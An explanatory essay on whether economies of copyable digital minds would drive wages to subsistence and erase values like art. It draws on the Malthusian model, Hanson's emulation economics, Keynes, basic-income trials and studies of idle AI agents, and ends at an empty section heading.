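# Can economies with digital minds and agents sustain values beyond survival and reproduction?

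## What is a Malthusian economy, and what would it mean to lose values in one?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, whether copied from a human brain or built from scratch. Digital minds that earned wages would have to pay for hardware and electricity, much as human workers pay for food and shelter. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether an economy full of such workers would leave them, or the humans alongside them, anything to spend on what they value for its own sake.

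Suppose a digital worker translates contracts for one credit an hour and needs 18 credits a day to keep running. It works 18 hours and plays music for the other six. A rival with the same skills and costs works all 24 hours and saves the extra six credits towards hardware for a copy of itself, which never plays music either. As the copies multiply, more translators compete for the same contracts and the hourly rate falls. Once the rate reaches three-quarters of a credit, 24 hours of work earns exactly 18 credits, so the first worker must give up music entirely or stop running. This example leaves out possibilities such as the first worker owning shares or the rival finding no more hardware to buy. Much of the disagreement is about whether such omissions matter.

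Music is a non-instrumental value for the first worker, which wants to play for its own sake rather than to survive, earn or reproduce. Art, friendship, play and knowledge are the usual examples, though each can also be instrumental. A translator that practised scales to impress clients would be using music as a tool. The 18 credits are the worker's subsistence income, the amount that just keeps it going. The surplus is the income or output left after everyone's subsistence is covered, and non-instrumental spending normally has to come out of it.

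The digital mind discussed most often in this literature is the emulation, a simulation of a particular human brain detailed enough to behave as that person would. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls making one "uploading". It would involve slicing and scanning a preserved brain, reconstructing its network of neurons from the images, and running that network on a powerful computer using models of each type of neuron (Bostrom 2009, *The Future of Humanity*). Bostrom leaves open whether an emulation would be conscious. He argues that the practical consequences would be large either way, but that the answer would matter a great deal to how valuable such a world would be. AI agents, by contrast, are present-day systems that take actions towards a goal over many steps. Calling them agents implies nothing about whether they have experiences or interests.

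### The model

The story of the two translators is a version of an argument that the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus published in 1798. Malthus held that nothing could lift the lower classes out of poverty for good, because better-off parents would raise more surviving children, and the extra mouths would eat up the gain. Economists now write the argument as a short model. Output depends on technology, a resource and people:

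Y = A·R^a·N^(1−a)

Y is total output, A is the level of technology, R is a resource whose quantity cannot grow (land, in Malthus's day) and N is the population, all of whom work. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how heavily production leans on the fixed resource. If a is one half, doubling the population on the same land raises output by only 41%, so each person has less to work with and produces less. Dividing by N gives income per head:

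Y/N = A·(R/N)^a

In the other half of the model, population grows while income per head exceeds subsistence and shrinks when income falls below it. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870, uses a separate equation for each of the two standard channels. Higher wages raise births (the "preventive check") and reduce deaths (the "positive check"), and lower wages do the reverse.

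Population stops changing when A·(R/N)^a equals the subsistence income s, which happens at N = R·(A/s)^(1/a). Better technology therefore raises the number of people the economy ends up with and leaves their long-run income where it was. With a at one half, 100 units of land and a subsistence income of 1, a doubling of technology plays out like this:

| Stage | Technology | Population | Output | Income per head |
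|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Just after it | 2 | 100 | 200 | 2.00 |
| Population has doubled | 2 | 200 | 283 | 1.41 |
| Population stops growing | 2 | 400 | 400 | 1.00 |

The economy ends with four times as many people at the old income. Some versions of the model give a different multiple. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) applies the exponent to technology as well as land, so doubling its A doubles the population. The two versions differ only in the units they use for technology.

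Their version also shows that parents' preferences, not hunger, determine long-run income. Parents divide their income between their own consumption and their children, and population holds steady when each adult raises exactly one child. If a child costs 10 units to raise and parents devote a quarter of their income to children, incomes settle at 40. If parents devote half, incomes settle at 20. The "subsistence" income to which the economy returns is therefore the income at which people just replace themselves, and it is higher when they devote more of their income to things besides children. A population of music lovers with small families could live rather well at its Malthusian level indefinitely, provided that no group within it preferred larger families, a condition on which most of the arguments about competition and values depend.

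### The way out

Income per head grows at roughly the growth rate of technology minus *a* times the growth rate of population. If *a* is one half and technology improves by 2% a year, incomes rise only if population grows by less than 4% a year. At 1% population growth, they rise by about 1.5% a year; at 6%, they fall by about 1%. A population growing at 4% a year doubles roughly every 18 years. Human families would struggle to keep up that pace, but software, which Bostrom thinks could copy itself in minutes or hours, would not.

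Incomes can also stay above subsistence without rising forever. As people get richer, population growth speeds up until it cancels the effect of new technology. Income then levels off, and it stays at that higher level as long as technology keeps improving. The level is higher when population growth responds less to income. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) used records of wages and population to estimate this response for England between 1250 and 1870. They found that a doubling of real incomes added only about 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade. In the version of their model that allows for changes in the number of days people worked, productivity growth of 3% a decade was enough to double the long-run wage, and 6% would have quadrupled it.

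England escaped the Malthusian economy partly through faster technical growth and partly because production came to depend less on land. In that same variant, productivity did not grow until 1600, then grew by about 3% a decade until 1800 and about 6% a decade after 1810. Coal-fired steam engines supplied energy that had previously required land, and the exponent a fell from 0.49 before industry to 0.22 by 1860. Under the condition above, these changes raise the dividing line for population growth from about 6% a decade to about 27%. The main estimates, which hold working days constant, show smaller changes in the same direction (productivity growth of 2% and then 5%, and an exponent that falls from 0.54 to 0.29). An economy can thus escape by depending less on the scarce resource as well as by inventing faster, so it matters a good deal for digital minds whether hardware and energy would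 behave more like farmland or more like coal.

Population growth later slowed. As societies grew richer, they went through what is called the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first while birth rates stay high, so population surges, and then birth rates fall too. Bouscasse and colleagues note that the link between income and fertility turned negative in the late 19th and 20th centuries, and suggest that the rising value of education and women's growing bargaining power within marriage may be reasons. Malthus wrote during the surge and assumed it would be permanent, since he had no way to foresee the fall in birth rates.

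Falling fertility reflects how people behave now, and it could reverse. Bostrom's chapter *The Future of Humanity* (not his longer paper of the same title) says that human reproductive habits are not at an evolutionary equilibrium. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, averaged nine children per woman and kept growing even though many members left. If present conditions stayed the same for long enough, he argues, such groups and dispositions would spread, and Malthus would eventually be right. This is a strong assumption, and he does not think it describes the actual future. Still, a low average birth rate offers less security than it appears to when some families have many more children than others.

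### How well the model fits the past

Ashraf and Galor ran the best-known test of the Malthusian model. If the model holds, countries with better land or older agriculture should have had denser populations by 1500, but not higher incomes. They used the number of years since a country's inhabitants took up farming as a proxy for technology, reasoning that early farmers got a head start in writing, metalwork and transport. Among the 31 countries with income estimates for 1500, 1% more productive land went with 0.58% higher population density and only 0.04% higher income. A 1% longer farming history went with 1.34% higher density and 0.16% higher income. Neither income effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for land is fairly precise, with a margin of error that reaches an income effect of about 0.09%, still far below the effect on density. The estimate for farming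 history is less precise and cannot exclude an income effect of around 0.4%.

The population figures are the weak point. They come from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) regards the atlas's pre-1500 figures for most countries as little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones also often seem to have decided what kind of economy a region had and then given it a population that such an economy could support. A regression of population on land quality may therefore recover their assumptions. Ashraf and Galor also split the atlas's regional totals among modern countries, and Guinnane counts three-quarters of their Western Hemisphere countries as "clones" produced this way. These problems do not show that the Malthusian prediction is false, but they make the cross-country result much weaker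 evidence than its precision suggests.

The evidence from England is stronger, because its wages and population are among the best-measured series of the period. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the population, and real wages rose substantially. By 1600 the population had recovered and wages had fallen back, and in 1630 both were almost exactly what they had been in 1300. This strongly supports the claim that when more people share the same land, each earns less. The claim that high wages then increase the population has weaker support. In the main estimate, the population took 354 years to recover half its losses after a plague, and in the version with varying working days it took 116 years.

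The model has irritated historians for a related reason. In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), the ancient historian Bret Devereaux complains about readers who insist that Roman institutions cannot have left ordinary people better off than Spartan ones, since any gain would soon have vanished into a larger and equally miserable population. He accepts the logic but rejects the premises, because pre-modern populations grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a new technique usually arrived before they reached their limit. An improvement that lasts for several centuries is also real to the people who live during that time. Other historians point to long periods of flourishing, such as Song China or the Dutch golden age, and some have taken them as evidence against Malthus altogether. Bouscasse and colleagues think the model can accommodate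 these periods, because the pull back towards subsistence is so weak that modest technical progress could hold wages up for hundreds of years.

The model gets the direction of the pull right, but before industry the pull was usually too slow to take full effect. That is doubtful reassurance about digital minds, because the slowness came from human reproduction. Devereaux also observes that two societies can eat the same 3,000 calories a head while one has tiled roofs, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct, and the other lives in mud huts with none of these. So however fast the pull is, food income determines how many people there are but not everything about how they live.

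### Three ways to lose a value

People who worry that a Malthusian economy would destroy what they value may mean that workers would become poor, that minds with their values would lose ground to others, or that minds would change until they no longer held those values. Writers often conflate these outcomes, although any one can happen without the others.

Poverty is what the musician suffered when the hourly rate fell. It is a loss for workers, and it need not be one for the whole economy. Go back to the table, with technology at 2, and suppose that a handful of owners hold all the land and hire workers at a competitive wage, which is what the last worker adds to output. With a at one half, that wage is half of output per worker. The population now stops growing at 100 workers, not 400. Output is 200, of which the workers receive 100, or subsistence each, and the owners receive the other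 100 as rent. Every worker is at the minimum, and half of all output is surplus. (The example assumes that the owners do not spend their rent on raising more workers.)

A society can have a wealthy class even if its average income is exactly at the replacement level. *The economics of early inequality* models societies in which elites eat well and raise more children than they need to replace themselves, while commoners raise too few. Some elite children become commoners in every generation, and the average income stays the same while the elite remains comfortable. Whether anyone can pay for music in such an economy depends on who the owners are and what they like. Poverty alone doesn't eliminate a value either, since very poor societies have kept up art and ritual.

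Displacement can shrink a group's share of the population without reducing its numbers. Suppose that 1,000 musicians just replace themselves while ten workers with no interest in music double in number every year. After ten years the musicians have gone from 99% of the population to 9%, even if none of them has lost any money. Whether this counts as a loss depends on the value in question. Someone who wants there to be music in the world needs the 1,000 to survive and keep their property, but someone who wants most of the world's resources to go towards things like music has already lost nearly everything. On either view, the musicians' position gets worse if the newcomers take their hardware or bid up its price until the musicians cannot afford to run.

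The remaining possibility is that the worker stays but its wants are changed. An employer might train its translators to be indifferent to music, because an indifferent translator works 24 hours without complaint. Bostrom expects that drugs and other neurotechnologies will increasingly let people reshape their own personality, attachments and moral character, and he presents this as a way for them to become who they want to be. Others could use the same techniques for different purposes. An engineer with access to a digital mind's code might change a disposition in an afternoon, while biological evolution needs many generations. Neither income statistics nor a head count would show the change, and the worker itself might sincerely report that nothing was missing. Six extra credits a day would restore the impoverished musician's free time, but they would not restore a lost wish to play. With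 the rate at three-quarters of a credit, the musician might even make the edit itself, having decided that wanting to play and never being able to was worse than not wanting to.

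## What do people and AI agents do when their survival is secure?

The digital musician described at the start had six free hours a day and spent them playing. Whether real people would use a surplus that way is partly an empirical question. In the best-known forecast, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes expected living standards in the more advanced countries to be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. Once their basic needs were met, people would turn to other purposes and work perhaps fifteen hours a week. He thought even those hours would be largely for the workers' own good, because the habit of toil was so old that most people would be unhappy without some work, though three hours a day would be enough.

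Incomes in Britain and the United States have since grown by about as much as he expected, but working hours have fallen much less.

### How much time off people took

*How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026) combines labour surveys from 160 countries with 97% of the world's population. People with jobs work an average of 43 hours a week. In the United States, adults aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, work an average of about 30 hours a week, about the same as in 1900.

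The American figure combines a large fall in men's hours of paid work with a large rise in women's, and in many countries the two roughly cancel out. The surveys also leave out cooking, cleaning and childcare at home, so a woman who moved from housework to an office job counts as having started work. Hours per worker, however, have fallen substantially. Our World in Data reports a drop of nearly 60% in Germany, from more than 3,000 hours a year in the late 19th century to less than 1,500 in the 2010s, and of around 40% in the UK. Still, 1,500 hours a year is about 29 a week, nearly twice what Keynes predicted.

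In *The 15‐Hour Week*, Crafts (2022) calculates that the hours of leisure and housework a person in the UK could expect over a lifetime rose by 58% between 1931 and 2011, rather more than Keynes would have expected. Longer retirements account for much of the increase. They are expensive, and Crafts points out that saving for them makes it harder to work only fifteen hours a week before retirement.

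Gethin and Saez find only a weak tendency for people in richer countries to work less. Hours per adult are slightly lower in poor and rich countries than in middle-income countries, and income explains little of the variation. France, South Africa and Afghanistan have some of the shortest hours, while Madagascar, Vietnam and China have some of the longest. Teenagers and older people do work much less in rich countries, but national income no longer predicts their hours after accounting for schooling and public pensions. For adults of prime working age, Gethin and Saez's longer paper, *Global Working Hours*, reports that high labour taxes go with shorter hours, but that this link disappears after controlling for working-time rules and the size of the formal sector. They conclude that societies choose their hours through public policy and don't simply work less as they get richer.

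Other economists give income a bigger role. In *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos found that adults in poor countries work substantially more than adults in rich ones. *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?* presents a model in which most of the difference arises because people value leisure more as their incomes rise. Controlling for regulation may also understate the effect of income, since richer voters may demand shorter hours and better pensions. But Bick and colleagues also find that within the richest countries, people on higher wages work at least as much as those on lower wages.

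If rising income is enough to make people take more leisure, a prosperous emulation with human tastes would take time off unprompted. If leisure also depends on pensions, schools and limits on the working week, someone would have to set up equivalent institutions for digital minds, though pensions and schools have no obvious use for a mind that never ages or needs schooling.

### What people did with free money

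Experiments can separate the effect of income from that of institutions by giving money to randomly chosen people. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied a programme in which two non-profit organisations gave 1,000 low-income Americans an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 when they joined. Their average household income was about $29,900, which the larger payment raised by around 40%.

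Recipients worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, a reduction of roughly 5%. Their partners cut back by a similar amount. The share of recipients in work fell by 3.9 percentage points, and most of the lost hours came from people leaving their jobs. Many low-paid jobs don't let people choose their hours, so workers who wanted a slightly shorter week may have had to choose between keeping their old hours and quitting.

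Participants also recorded their days in a phone app, in 15-minute blocks. The freed time went mostly to leisure, with some going to travel and other activities. However, leisure was the largest category only when time spent alone and time spent with others were combined, and neither rose by a statistically significant amount on its own. The researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients reported higher wellbeing in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second.

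This result is fairly disappointing for anyone who hoped that people would use free money to do creative work, such as writing novels. It is also a limited test of abundance, because a thousand dollars a month doesn't secure an American household's survival and the recipients knew that the payments would stop. Someone who gave up a job to learn the cello would have had to find another job three years later. The amount of leisure also doesn't measure its value, since someone could spend an hour alone practicing the cello or watching television.

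A smaller German trial, described in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025), found no significant reduction in working hours. Mental health and life satisfaction improved, and the gains lasted long enough to show up in the overall results. Recipients gave just under 8% of the money to charity or to family and friends, and saved more than a third of it, according to WU Vienna's *Empirical Research*. With only 107 recipients, the trial could easily have missed a cut in hours as modest as the American one.

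The best evidence that people pursue what they value once their survival is secure comes from people who already knew what they wanted to do. *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model* (2025), a study of a guaranteed income for artists in New York State, reports that recipients spent 3.9 more hours a week on their art and 2.4 fewer on other work. Their annual earnings fell from both art and other jobs, so they don't seem to have used the extra hours to make money. Extra income appears to help people follow a vocation they already have, but it is much less clear whether it helps others find one.

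### How a surplus can disappear without anyone enjoying it

Keynes saw one reason why growing wealth might not free people from economic striving. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only because meeting them puts them above their neighbours. Food and warmth are mostly absolute needs, while having the grandest house on the street is a relative one. Economists call the things that meet relative needs positional goods, because their worth depends on having more than others. Growing wealth can't meet these needs for everyone, since even if every house gets bigger, only one can be the grandest on the street.

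Suppose two digital musicians each have six free hours a day. Each values an hour of playing at 1. They also care about who has the better virtual concert hall. Being ahead is worth 4, being level is worth 2 and being behind is worth nothing. Upgrading the hall takes an extra hour and a half of work every day.

| Upgrades each has bought | Hours of music left | Total value to each | Value to one who buys the next upgrade alone |
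|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | – |

At every stage, each musician does better by upgrading, whatever the other does. If the rival upgrades, matching the upgrade costs 1.5 and restores 2. So both keep buying upgrades until neither has any time to play, and they end up level, as they began. Neither is poor and no new minds arrive to compete for work, yet they use up their whole surplus. If both were richer, they would only keep upgrading for longer.

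The example assumes that the last hour of music is worth no more than the first. If it were worth more, the musicians would stop sooner. They could also agree to a limit. Chess players compete for a title that only one of them can hold, and most seem to enjoy it, partly because the rules prevent either player from buying extra time on the clock. Working-time laws may similarly limit competition among people who would otherwise stay late to outdo their colleagues, although we can't tell from data on hours how much of the world's work is done for that reason.

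Digital minds would not necessarily share this problem. An emulation would presumably inherit the status concerns of the person it was copied from, but someone designing a mind from scratch could leave them out.

Keynes also described people who never spend their surplus because they always expect to do better by waiting. He borrowed a scene from Lewis Carroll in which a tailor comes to collect £2,000 from a Professor. The Professor offers to double the sum if the tailor waits another year, and the tailor happily agrees, as he does every year. Waiting can be a good strategy for someone who eventually collects, but a tailor who waits forever never gets to use the money.

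### Purposes when nothing needs doing

Keynes worried that people with free time would have no idea how to fill it. He thought most of the idle rich of his day had failed badly at this. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom extends this worry to an imagined world in which technology can do everything better than people can. People there would lose their paid work and also the practical reasons for much of what they do in their leisure, which would be harder to cope with. They would have little reason to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to practise the piano if a machine could put the skill directly into their brains.

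Bostrom thinks people would still have a good deal to value and do. Pleasure, beauty and activities that people enjoy for their own sake would need no further use. People could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club and under the rules, rather than by carrying it there, and no machine can do that on the golfer's behalf. Other people would also give us purposes. If your friend wants you to sing at her wedding, or you have promised to keep up a family tradition, a machine can't take your place, however well it performs.

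One serious objection is that a purpose you can drop at will may be too weak to organize a life around. A doctor gets up at night because a patient will suffer otherwise, but nothing bad happens if the golfer stays in bed. People in Bostrom's world could also change what they care about, so a struggling golfer could edit out the wish to play well. Purposes that come from other people are harder to drop, since the friend would still be disappointed. But they last only as long as the friend wants the song, and she could edit out that wish too. Perhaps people would bind themselves to some of their attachments, much as they now make vows. The objection seems right about the golfer, although plenty of people have built happy lives around things that didn't need doing.

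### AI agents without a task

Current AI agents offer a different kind of evidence, because researchers can give them free time and read everything they produce. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each. Szeider told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent had a memory store and could message a human operator, who mostly just replied. Each run lasted ten cycles, and each new cycle started from the note the agent had written at the end of the previous one.

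Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven runs, including all six by OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agent set itself a project. One o3 agent designed a new version of an algorithm modelled on ant trails, wrote a simulation it could not run, and then found four bugs by working through the code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted the first thing it would do in its next cycle, got it wrong and revised the experiment. In the remaining seven runs, including all three by Claude Opus 4.1, the agent turned to philosophy, mostly about its own nature.

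Anthropic saw a more extreme result when its researchers connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended prompts. In at least nine out of ten conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence, and many conversations moved on to effusive thanks and spiritual themes. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card, the technical document released with it in May 2025, and said it had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

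Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for these results, and there are good reasons to agree. The results may therefore not show what the agents care about. A language model first learns to predict how human writing continues, and that writing includes many stories and essays in which a machine, left alone, wonders what it is. Szeider's prompt encouraged exploration and ended by telling the agent to enjoy itself, which makes similar writing more likely. Developers then train their models further to be useful in different ways, which could explain why one company's models start projects while another's start philosophising. Both set-ups also feed the models' output back into them, so a slight tendency at the start can come to dominate the conversation.

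None of this quite settles whether the agents' preferences are their own, since people also pick up their love of music from those around them, and it is still theirs. A better test is whether an agent keeps returning to an activity when the prompt changes, and whether it will give anything up to do so. Szeider used one prompt, and his agents had no running costs to meet and no paid work to turn down, so an agent that wrote about identity for ten cycles did not choose it over anything it needed.

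It is mildly reassuring that no agent in these runs, when left to itself, asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its session. But the agents had only a notebook and someone to write to, and ten cycles is a short time.

### Wellbeing from fewer resources

Even a small surplus might be enough if digital minds could live well on very little. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that this is probably possible. They describe several ways a digital mind could become a "super-beneficiary", a being that gets far more wellbeing from its resources than a human can.

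The simplest advantage of digital minds is a lower cost of living. Virtual housing is cheaper than real housing, and a digital mind doesn't fall ill or grow old. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy budget that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. A digital mind could also run faster. Doubling its speed would need roughly twice the hardware, at least up to a point, so each subjective year would cost about the same. With enough hardware, it could live a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, while a rich human can buy only a little extra life.

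Designers might also remove some of the limits that evolution placed on pleasure. Humans get bored, and they stop enjoying food when they are full. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that pain may be more intense than pleasure because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few seconds, in a fire for example, whereas no single meal matters nearly as much. An engineered mind would not have to inherit this imbalance. They also note that pleasure drawn from status is inherently scarce, so minds that did without it would avoid competing for status.

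If all this is right, humans and super-beneficiaries could share resources with little loss to either. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans the rest. Measured by total wellbeing, the third option is about 99.99% as good as the second. They think it might also be at least 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the economy so large that 0.01% of it would be a fortune.

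The argument assumes that a suitably built AI could be conscious, which it would have to be to feel pleasure rather than only act delighted. Models' writing about themselves provides little evidence of whether they are conscious. When Szeider had each of his six models rate all 18 runs on a ten-point scale of conscious experience, the same run could score anywhere from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated it.

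Shulman and Bostrom think preferences are less of a problem. If having a preference just means behaving in ways that the preference helps to explain, an AI can have one without being conscious, and it could be very easy to satisfy. Their examples include a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. It is harder to say whether satisfying this preference would make the mind better off, and many people would think a mind needs to feel something before anything can be good for it.

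The fourteen-star mind also shows how an economy could be full of satisfied minds and still have lost art and friendship. Shulman and Bostrom reply that virtual reality could also provide close equivalents of love, knowledge and achievement using few resources. That would help a great deal, but only if someone chose to build minds that wanted those things.

So far, all the surpluses have either come from outside or been hypothetical. Non-profits paid the American recipients, and an operator hosted Szeider's agents. None of this tests whether a surplus would last if the people or agents living on it had to defend it against competitors. Keynes made his forecast assuming no important wars and no important increase in population, and falling fertility has since made the second condition easier for humans to meet. Shulman and Bostrom warn that it may be much harder to meet for digital minds,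 which are so easy to copy.

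## Why might minds that can be copied push wages back to subsistence?

Raising and training a human worker takes around twenty years. A digital mind that has learned a trade can become two trained workers as soon as someone supplies the hardware. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson concluded that open competition among such minds, which he then called "uploads" and later "emulations", would push pay down to little more than what it costs to run one. He reached the same conclusion in a mathematical model in 2001 and a book in 2016.

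### One lawyer, many copies

Hanson first considers an emulation who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would have her skills and memories but not her spouse, job or possessions. She might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, and she thinks this only requires wages that cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn far more than that minimum, an investor can lend the copy the price of its hardware, and the copy can repay the loan and still be glad to exist.

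The same reasoning applies to the next copy, and every copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers what they can charge. Even if many emulations refuse to copy themselves on these terms, a few willing ones are enough to push wages down, because each can fill any number of posts. Wages fall to roughly the lowest pay that any capable lawyer will accept for a copy. By then there are more lawyers than before, many of the original ones are out of work, and a large fraction of the profession are copies of one person.

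Hanson says wages could stop falling either when no capable emulation thinks a copy is worth making at the going wage, or when emulations cannot keep running on any less. He expects wages to drop well below what most people today would accept, because the emulations that accept the least will leave the most copies, and lenders will seek them out as the most likely to repay. He does not expect emulations to become as poor as possible, because they would give up frills but keep any spending, including some leisure, that made them more productive in the long run.

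To see how far the wage would fall, suppose 1,000 workers do a job that pays $60,000 a year, and a digital mind that can do the same job costs $10,000 a year to run. Suppose also that employers spend $60 million a year on this work whatever the wage, so halving the wage doubles the number they hire.

| Stage | Yearly running cost | Minds at work | Wage | Left over for each mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
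| Before copying | $10,000 | 1,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| Copies enter | $10,000 | 3,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Entry stops | $10,000 | 6,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Hardware gets cheaper | $1,000 | 6,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Copies enter again | $1,000 | 20,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Entry stops again | $1,000 | 60,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

As long as the figure in the last column is above zero, someone can gain by running another copy. The assumption about employers' spending changes the number of copies but not the final wage. Training also makes little difference to the wage, because copies share its cost. A $1 million course spread over 6,000 copies and ten years adds about $17 a year to the cost of each copy.

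After the second fall in wages, the minds can still afford the same hardware, because $1,000 now buys what used to cost $10,000. But they get no lasting benefit from the lower price. A human who needs $20,000 a year for food and rent is worse off, and has to leave the job once wages fall below that, before entry first stops at $10,000.

### Fast growth with falling wages

Machines have mostly raised human wages so far, but Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) explains why this might not last. Jobs depend on one another, so when computers do a few of them better, the people doing the rest become more valuable. But as computers get cheaper, they also take over more jobs. In the model, the first effect is larger while computers do a small share of the work, so wages rise for a long time. Once computers do most of the work, the second effect can outweigh the first, and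 wages then fall.

Once machines can replace workers outright, investors can put their money into either another digital worker or another ordinary computer. They keep choosing whichever earns more until both earn the same. The wage then follows the price of computers:

wage = price of a computer × (interest rate + rate at which computer prices are falling)

The falling price matters because an investor who buys now could have waited and paid less. If interest is 10% a year and prices halve every two years, a $22,400 computer has to earn about $10,000 a year. About $2,240 of that covers interest, and the rest makes up for the computer's loss of value. Two years later the same computer costs half as much, and the wage has halved too.

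Hanson's growth rate for the whole economy comes from a second formula:

growth = (T + α·H + γ·C) / (1 − β − γ)

T is the growth rate of general technology, H is the growth rate of the human population and C is the rate at which computer prices fall. The exponents α, β and γ measure how much production depends on labour, ordinary capital and computers. Hanson sets these exponents at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. He sets T at 1% a year and H at 1.5%, and assumes computer prices halve every two years, which makes C about 35%. With these values, the economy grows 4.3% a year. When computers can do all the work, labour's 0.25 moves from α to γ, and growth rises to 45% a year.

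In a year of such growth, output rises by 57% and the wage falls by 29%, which means the number of digital workers more than doubles. Wages can therefore fall every year even in an economy that grows ten times as fast as ours.

*The Age of Em* goes further and assumes that the economy doubles every month. A population that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Under the escape condition described earlier, if a fixed resource had half the weight in production, technology would have to improve 64-fold in that year to keep income per head steady. Even if the resource had only the much smaller weight that land had in England by 1860, technology would have to improve about sixfold.

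That calculation assumes that something important stays scarce. If factories could also double the number of computers, power stations and buildings every month, output per mind would not have to fall. Wages still couldn't stay far above running costs, because copies would keep entering any job that paid more. Hanson's argument requires only that hardware is for sale and that minds are willing to run on it, whereas Malthus's required a shortage of land.

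The claim that the economy would double every month is one of the weaker parts of the book. Hanson bases it partly on 3D printers that can print about half their own parts in three days, and partly on how much faster each past economic era grew than the one before. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, wrote in a 2016 Econlib review that he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. He expects planning rules, scarce natural resources and jobs that emulations do badly to slow growth. He is probably right that a doubling time of a few weeks is too short, but wages would still fall to subsistence with much slower growth, because copying only has to keep up with the demand for workers.

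### Life on a subsistence wage

For a human, subsistence has usually meant hunger and cold. An emulation at subsistence can pay for its hardware, power and cooling but not much else. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson argues that such an emulation need not feel hunger, pain, sickness or exhaustion, and that it could spend its free time in beautiful virtual places. It would work perhaps 12 hours of each day as it experiences time.

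Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. If hardware cost $10,000, wages could reach $40,000. Some of the difference has to pay for rest, because a mind that works 12 hours a day must earn enough in that time to pay for 24 hours of hardware. The digital musician might get a splendid concert hall for almost nothing, but an hour spent playing in it would use as much hardware as an hour of work.

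Digital minds could retire cheaply by running more slowly, because a slower mind needs proportionally less hardware. A mind that costs $10,000 a year at human speed would cost $10 a year at a thousandth of that speed. It would experience only about nine hours each year, and could expect to live only as long as the society around it remained stable.

Hanson expects short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", to do most of the work. An emulation would make a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur would retire or stop running by the end of the day. This would cut costs by a factor of two or three. He thinks emulations would see the end of a spur as choosing not to remember something, rather than as a death. Bostrom is less comfortable with this. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 18*, which summarises part of his book *Superintelligence*, describes switching off such a copy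 as in a sense killing a person.

Hanson thinks these lives would be worth living. He argues that they would be physically comfortable, that the work would be at least fairly interesting, and that poverty would carry less shame when nearly everyone was poor. He also points out that near-subsistence wages were normal for almost all humans until a few centuries ago. Caplan replies that this history would hardly console a parent whose child was going to earn such a wage.

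Caplan's more serious objection is that employers could deliberately make emulations feel pain and hunger so that they work harder. Hanson had answered that employers in advanced industries rarely use pain today, which suggests it doesn't motivate skilled workers very well. Caplan thinks employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and Caplan regards their fear of execution as a powerful motivator.

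Hanson accepts that emulations could be slaves, but argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning them. This argument applies to owners who want to keep the worker's pay, but not to owners who think fear will get more work out of the same hardware. If fear did that, using it would be profitable at any wage. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson treats the core of the dispute as whether docile slaves would be more productive than other workers. The Soviet example shows that frightened scientists can do difficult work, but not that they do it better than willing ones. If frightened workers did perform better, competition would reward the most cruel employers, and Hanson's workers would need legal protection to stay comfortable, which his low-regulation scenario mostly leaves out.

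Hanson also says that most emulations would think it good to be one. That is likely, but investors would mainly copy people who were content with hard terms. Someone who loves work is not mistaken about their own life just because an employer benefits from that. Still, the contentment of a billion copies of one workaholic would be little evidence that the rest of us would enjoy living that way. Bostrom leaves the question open, partly because we don't know whether happiness makes a mind work harder.

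### What the wage result depends on

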